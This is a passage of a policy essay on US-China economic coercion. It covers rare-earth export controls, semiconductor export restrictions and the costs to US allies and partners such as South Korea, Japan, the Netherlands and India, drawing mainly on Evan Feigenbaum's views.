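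CIPS may not need to rival SWIFT to serve Beijing's purpose. Fishman thinks Beijing wants a backup that it could expand quickly if it lost access to the dollar. He counts roughly 1,700 participants in CIPS in 2026.

Fishman also describes a choice that applies to the chip controls. Washington can let China grow more dependent on American technology and use the threat of a cut-off to deter an attack on Taiwan, or it can cut off the technology now to weaken China before any war starts. It cannot do both with the same chips, and since 2022 it has mostly chosen to cut China off.

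### The rare-earth dispute

Rare earths are a group of metals used in products from smartphones to fighter jets. Manufacturers need some of them for the powerful magnets in electric motors and missiles. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In 2024 it earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting the metals and magnets, so it can withhold them without losing much revenue.

Trump announced his worldwide tariffs on 2 April 2025. Two days later Beijing imposed export controls on seven rare-earth elements. Ford ran short of magnets and temporarily closed the factory that makes its Explorer, and the arms maker Raytheon had to search for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles. Washington also had chokepoints and froze sales of jet engines, according to The Diplomat's *Rare Earths Are the Key to Winning the China-US Trade War* (2025). After talks in London in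 June, Trump announced that rare-earth exports would resume and that Chinese students would get their visas.

Feigenbaum was unimpressed. He said Americans would go back to buying the magnets they had bought before April, but would now pay a 55 per cent tax on Chinese goods. He did think the dispute had shown both governments how vulnerable they were, which ought to encourage them to make deals.

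After the Commerce Department tightened its export controls that autumn, Beijing added five more elements to its list on 9 October and announced the 0.1 per cent rule, which also covered some semiconductor materials. The German Marshall Fund's *Rare Earth Statecraft Phase Two* lists offsetting Western chip restrictions among Beijing's motives. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month. Washington withdrew its new measures and, according to Fishman, began to relax its limits on Nvidia's chips. Beijing paused the October rules for a year.

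UTS notes that the pause left the April licensing system fully in place. Beijing kept the controls that were already working and gave up a threat it had not yet carried out. China shipped the United States 333 tons of yttrium, which coats jet engine turbines, in the eight months before April 2025 and 17 tons afterwards, according to *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026) from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD).

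In June 2026 Beijing added MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the two American companies at the centre of Washington's effort to replace Chinese supplies, to its export-control blacklist. FDD declared the truce over, but that was premature. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November Beijing extended the pause on the October rules until 10 January 2027. According to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), it later extended a similar suspension for gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, but kept its ban on sales to American military users. A government can use two-month extensions as leverage repeatedly, because the threat returns each time one runs out.

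Feigenbaum's judgement has held up well on tariffs. It has held up less well on chip controls, because Beijing would hardly have used its best leverage to resist American export controls if they did no harm. Beijing then turned down the H200 chips that Trump offered, so stopping new restrictions may have mattered more to it than buying from Nvidia.

### How long the leverage lasts

Feigenbaum called America's dependence on Chinese minerals "more of a short-term problem than a forever problem", because the United States, Australia and others are already developing alternatives. He was less sure about other goods, such as printed circuit boards, which hold and connect the chips in almost every electronic device. He said China is "completely dominant" in them, though he gave no market share, and that buyers would need a while to adapt if it stopped selling. By Fishman's test, the boards would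 not be a chokepoint if factories outside China could expand quickly, as American mask makers did.

American officials have talked of ending US dependence on Chinese rare earths in 18 months, while the Chinese expect it to take at least five years, according to Evan Medeiros of Georgetown University in AFPC-USA's *How the US-China Race Shifted from Tariffs to Chokepoints*. Medeiros suspects the actual time is somewhere in between, and adds that halving the dependence would already reduce Beijing's leverage. Beijing can delay this by increasing exports as well as by restricting them. Industry experts quoted in S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) warn that freer Chinese exports could threaten billions of dollars of American government investment in rival projects.

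China might well have built these weapons without an American model. It was punishing Norway ten years before it had a sanctions law, and all the laws in the table predate the chip controls of October 2022. But American pressure began before those controls. EIG's *The US-China Trade War* (2025) presents research by Medeiros and James Polk, who find that Chinese officials have been designing new economic weapons since the trade wars of Trump's first term. Most likely, Beijing already wanted to coerce other countries, and Washington gave it legal templates and a reason to hurry.

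China's economic weapons also frighten people they aren't aimed at. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted the firm Yardeni Research as seeing mounting signs that China "has gone too far this time", and suggested that other countries might side with Washington despite its tariffs. A few months later, ministers from more than 50 countries attended an American meeting on critical minerals. But fear can also help Beijing. The June blacklist forbids anyone in any country to pass Chinese-origin materials to the two American companies. FDD doubts that Beijing will enforce this abroad, but a supplier in Australia or Malaysia has to consider that it might before investing.

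America's own threats have had the same effect on its allies. Fishman reports that European governments are paying for "sovereign clouds" outside Washington's control, although Washington has not yet used its dominance in cloud computing against them.

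## Allied coordination and its costs for Asian partners

The chip controls depend on allies that have begun to protect themselves against American pressure. In 2023 Feigenbaum and Szubin called the strength of US partnerships "the most valuable weapon in America's economic arsenal". A year later Feigenbaum wrote that Washington was also using its controls to "persuade and sometimes coerce" allies and partners to restrict China's access to technology.

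### A coalition for a crisis

The 2023 remark was about a grave confrontation, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Feigenbaum and Szubin based it on the sanctions against Russia, which they thought would have had "a fraction of the bite" without Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others. Those governments put up with inflation and high energy bills because Russia had invaded Ukraine. With the chip controls, Washington is asking partners to give up sales in peacetime to prevent a military advantage that China might gain later.

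The two statements are therefore compatible. Together they suggest, though Feigenbaum does not say so, that if Washington bullies its partners over chips now, they may be less willing to help over Taiwan. But peacetime coordination could also make a crisis coalition stronger. The Russian case suggests that officials might have only a weekend to act, and those who had spent years agreeing on lists of equipment would already have the laws and contacts they needed.

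### Why Asian governments hold back

Feigenbaum told Pacific Polarity that most Asian governments do not have the luxury of breaking with China. They want growth, jobs and better-skilled workers, and China can offer something on each. He doubts that Malaysians, or even the Vietnamese despite their ambivalence about China, share Washington's security-focused view of the region.

Feigenbaum recalled Richard Armitage, his former boss at the State Department, saying that "to get China policy right, you need to get Asia policy right". Armitage meant that Washington could influence Beijing by working with China's neighbours. Feigenbaum thinks governments of both parties have reversed this, so that every American initiative in Asia now derives from competition with China. He made a similar complaint in April 2026, when petrol prices were rising and filling stations in Manila had run out of fuel.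 *In Its Iran War Debate, Washington Has Lost the Plot in Asia* (Feigenbaum, 2026) argued that the United States ignores the region's "lived experience" of the war at its peril.

Feigenbaum's favourite evidence that Asian countries can manage without Washington is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that President Obama defended in 2016 by warning that China would write the region's rules if America did not. Trump withdrew, and the other eleven countries completed the agreement without the United States or China. The example applies only loosely to chips, because these countries cannot easily equip an advanced chip factory without American technology. Washington therefore has more power to coerce them over chips than over trade.

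Tariffs make partners harder to persuade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested tariffs might help build a coalition against China. Feigenbaum replied that, if that were the goal, "you never would have tariffed all your partners in the first place".

Of these Asian partners, Feigenbaum knows India best. In the summer of 2025 Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods, then another 25 per cent over India's purchases of Russian oil, while giving China more time to negotiate. In Business Today's *Strangest story in US diplomacy* (2025), Feigenbaum said the United States had gone from organising a "counter China coalition" to a "counter India coalition". In *Donald Trump Risks Tanking Twenty-Five Years of U.S.-India Relations* (2025), he also saw signs of a new American technonationalism, with people around Trump who would rather keep technology at home than share it with foreign partners.

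In his own work on India, Feigenbaum had seen Washington gain a partner by loosening export controls. In Kuo's podcast interview *Trump's India Tariff Tirade* (2025), he recalled India's argument that America could not be its strategic partner while making it the main target of nonproliferation sanctions. The Bush administration accepted this argument, changed American law and won India an exception from the nuclear suppliers' rules.

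Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi later reached an agreement, which is the subject of Feigenbaum's *The Trump-Modi Trade Deal* (2026). The agreement supports those who had said that Trump blusters before he bargains. But Feigenbaum had been more worried about Indian domestic politics, where Trump's threats had made closeness to Washington a liability for the first time in two decades, and a lower tariff does not necessarily change that.

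### Japan and the Netherlands

Feigenbaum has written reports on Korean and Taiwanese technology, according to WWSG (2024), his speakers' agency. He does not appear to have commented directly on the chip rules of Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea, so applying his argument to them is an inference.

In October 2022 the United States restricted 11 types of chipmaking equipment for which China had no foreign substitute. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Washington acted before its allies because Chinese companies were stockpiling machines and because the administration wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. But if Dutch and Japanese firms kept selling, they could eventually take the business that American firms had lost. Trade lawyer Clete Willems told a House committee in February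 2023 that companies in both countries had said the American rules would help their sales in China, as WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules* reports.

War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* points out that Washington had to convince allied governments that slowing China's chip industry was urgent even in purely commercial fields. These governments were used to controlling goods with a clear military use.

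Japan and the Netherlands still agreed fairly quickly, reaching an unpublished deal with the United States in January 2023. In July Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, etching and coating silicon wafers. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards. Neither government named China as the target. The Hague had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China at the request of the first Trump administration. Jake Sullivan credits that administration with the idea in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), but he also says the administration was "burning credibility with our allies".

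Washington continued to make requests after the agreement. In 2024 it pressed both governments to stop their companies from servicing certain machines already in China. A lithography machine needs regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce the output of equipment that China had bought legally. According to the NZ Herald, Washington also wanted Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to make it harder for companies in third countries to supply China with products containing their technology. In effect, it was asking its allies for their own versions of the foreign direct product rule.

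Allied governments may lack the legal powers to match US export controls. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, distinguish controls on listed goods, particular buyers, particular uses and services. A country that relies on a list of goods can block the export of a machine or a spare part, but it needs a different power to stop an engineer from providing services in China.

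Washington combined persuasion with the threat of applying its foreign direct product rule. Japan and the Netherlands qualified for an exemption and kept control of their own companies' licences, but only by restricting those companies much as Washington wanted. The pending MATCH Act, which would ban all ASML immersion machines, would require more of both countries.

These cases do not strongly support Feigenbaum's account of reluctant Asian partners, which fits South Korea better. The Netherlands is in Europe, and Japan belongs to the Quad with the United States, India and Australia, a group whose members he regards as more receptive to the American message. Japan also has its own security worries about China.

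### South Korea's factories in China

Chips are about 20 per cent of South Korea's exports, and 60 per cent of those chips go to China, according to GMF's *South Korea as a Case Study in US Techno-Economic Statecraft*. Chips sold to China therefore make up roughly 12 per cent of the country's exports.

Samsung and SK Hynix also make memory chips in China, both DRAM, which a computer uses while it is working, and NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. Stangarone (2023) and Oxford Analytica's later *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports* give these shares of each company's output.

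| Output made in China | Stangarone, 2023 | Oxford Analytica, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung NAND (Xi'an) | 40% | about 30% |
| SK Hynix DRAM (Wuxi) | 50% | 35% |
| SK Hynix NAND (Dalian) | 30% or more | 37% |

The apparent fall in Samsung's NAND and SK Hynix's DRAM is uncertain because the two sources may have counted differently. By either count, the companies would struggle to replace the plants quickly.

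American extraterritorial rules had affected Samsung and SK Hynix since 2020, when Washington restricted chip supplies to Huawei, one of their customers (Triolo, 2024). The October 2022 rules threatened the two companies' factories in China, which need American equipment. Washington gave Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC a one-year exemption. Alan Estevez of the Commerce Department said, "We do not want to harm our allied companies" (The Asia Business Daily, *Samsung and SK Fear End of China Semiconductor Equipment Regulation Exemption*). In October 2023 the Commerce Department made the exemption open-ended for Samsung and SK Hynix by approving their Chinese factories as "validated end users", which can receive equipment without a separate licence for each shipment.

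In late August 2025, shortly after Trump met South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, the US Commerce Department announced that it would revoke this status in 120 days. It described the exemption as a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It planned to license what the factories needed to keep running but nothing for expansion or upgrades, according to TechSpot's *Samsung and SK Hynix suffer significant blow to their chipmaking activities*. SK Hynix's shares fell 4.8 per cent and Samsung's 3 per cent. At the end of the year the department gave both companies annual licences for 2026, so they can keep equipping the factories but have to plan one year at a time.

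A freeze on upgrades would badly hurt a memory factory because memory chips from different makers are largely interchangeable. Makers therefore compete on cost, which they cut by moving to newer production methods. The Diplomat (2025) predicted that Samsung and SK Hynix would move some production back to South Korea, where SK Hynix had spare capacity. It argued that this would help them make more advanced chips but would not solve the problem of competition from the Chinese memory makers YMTC and Changxin. It also suggested that Washington could use the licences to extract more Korean investment in the United States.

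South Korea's experience is the clearest example of the "sometimes coerce" in Feigenbaum's sentence. Its companies faced four sets of rules in a little over three years, and Washington imposed the harshest while negotiating over trade with Seoul. Washington's purpose was also unclear. It might want to stop China from learning from advanced factories in China, a security goal Seoul may share, or it might want Samsung to build in Texas, which would mean using a security rule to take business from an ally. A government that cannot tell which is the aim will find it hard to justify the cost to its voters.

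Some American analysts think Seoul should cooperate more closely anyway. ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) urges South Korea to align its export controls with American standards and to treat its heavy dependence on Chinese raw materials as a national security problem. ITIF concedes that full decoupling from China is unrealistic.

### Punishment from Beijing

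Partners also have to worry about Chinese retaliation. Fortune (2024) reported that when Washington pressed South Korea in 2024 to tighten its chip controls, Korean officials feared Chinese penalties on Samsung and SK Hynix. They had good reason, since Beijing had retaliated against South Korea before. In 2017 it closed Lotte's 90 supermarkets in China because the company had given up a golf course for the American missile defence site, and it told the Chinese travel industry to send fewer tour groups to South Korea. Feigenbaum and Szubin cite an estimate that South Korea lost $5.1 billion in revenue.

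The loss was about 0.3 per cent of the Korean economy, painful for Lotte but bearable for the country. Beijing left Korean memory chips alone because Chinese electronics factories needed them. As Chinese memory makers improve, Beijing will have less reason to hold back.

Feigenbaum and Szubin observe that China can frighten a single trading partner but has no coalition of its own. Australia and Lithuania withstood Chinese punishment with economic and political help from friends, but South Korea got little such help in 2017. Anyone asking South Korea to restrict chip exports today therefore has to say who would make up its losses if Beijing retaliated. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) study supports closer technological cooperation between Seoul and Washington, but warns that siding with the United States would expose South Korea to political pressure and industrial espionage from China.

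The Netherlands faced the same danger in 2025 over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company. Nexperia makes simple chips, among the cheapest in the industry, that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by a listed organisation, which would have covered Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at the company, citing fears that Nexperia's technology was leaving Europe. It denied acting under American pressure. Beijing then stopped Nexperia from exporting chips from China, where the company packages most of its output, and carmakers in several countries ran short.

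Washington suspended its new ownership rule for a year as part of the Trump-Xi truce, and Beijing began to allow civilian shipments. The Dutch government, which suspended its order in November, had risked its carmakers' supplies in a dispute that Washington and Beijing eased by bargaining with each other. Lawfare concludes that allies should respond to such pressure together by coordinating their export controls, sharing information and investing jointly in alternative supplies, for older chips as much as for AI processors. Feigenbaum and Szubin's point about Australia and Lithuania leads to much the same advice.

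### The case for joint controls

Supporters of tighter controls agree with Feigenbaum that the United States needs partners, though most are more willing than he is to ask them for sacrifices. The MIT Center for International Studies argues that Washington cannot substantially slow China without the allies that make memory chips and manufacturing equipment. Allen and Goldston think the success of the American strategy depends on whether allied governments can enforce their own controls, because the existing international arrangements are too slow and inflexible.

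They can also argue that the allies are protecting themselves, since Japan and South Korea are geographically much closer to China's military than the US mainland is. CNAS (2026) finds that Washington and Seoul have similar economic security priorities and have both suffered Chinese retaliation, but that similar priorities do not always produce cooperation. For example, South Korea can want a weaker Chinese military and still object to US restrictions on how a South Korean factory in Wuxi operates.

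The main precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members agreed on common lists of goods and enforced them under their own laws. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes a history full of rancour, though supporters of joint controls can point out that CoCom lasted 45 years. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan backed down within months.

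A few years later it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress punished both companies, and Japan tightened its export law. So American pressure failed when allies thought the rule was wrong, but worked when a company had broken a rule they all accepted. That fits CEPA's *Export Controls*, which warns Washington against coercing allies and overusing extraterritorial rules, but also calls on Europe to reform its fragmented controls and agree on a strategy for technology transfers to China.

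China is a harder target for export controls than the Soviet Union was because it trades far more with the countries that would have to restrict it. According to Brookings' *How South Korea sees technology competition with China and export controls*, South Korea had friction with Washington over chip exports in the 1980s even though it had no direct trade with the Soviet bloc. China is now South Korea's largest trading partner.

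To control chipmaking equipment, Washington mainly needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all treaty allies. Controls on computing power involve many more countries, because anyone with land and electricity can host a data centre. The rule of November 2026 applies to the kind of growth-minded Southeast Asian countries Feigenbaum had in mind. A Malaysian cloud company now needs Washington's permission to buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Johor, while an American company building next door does not.
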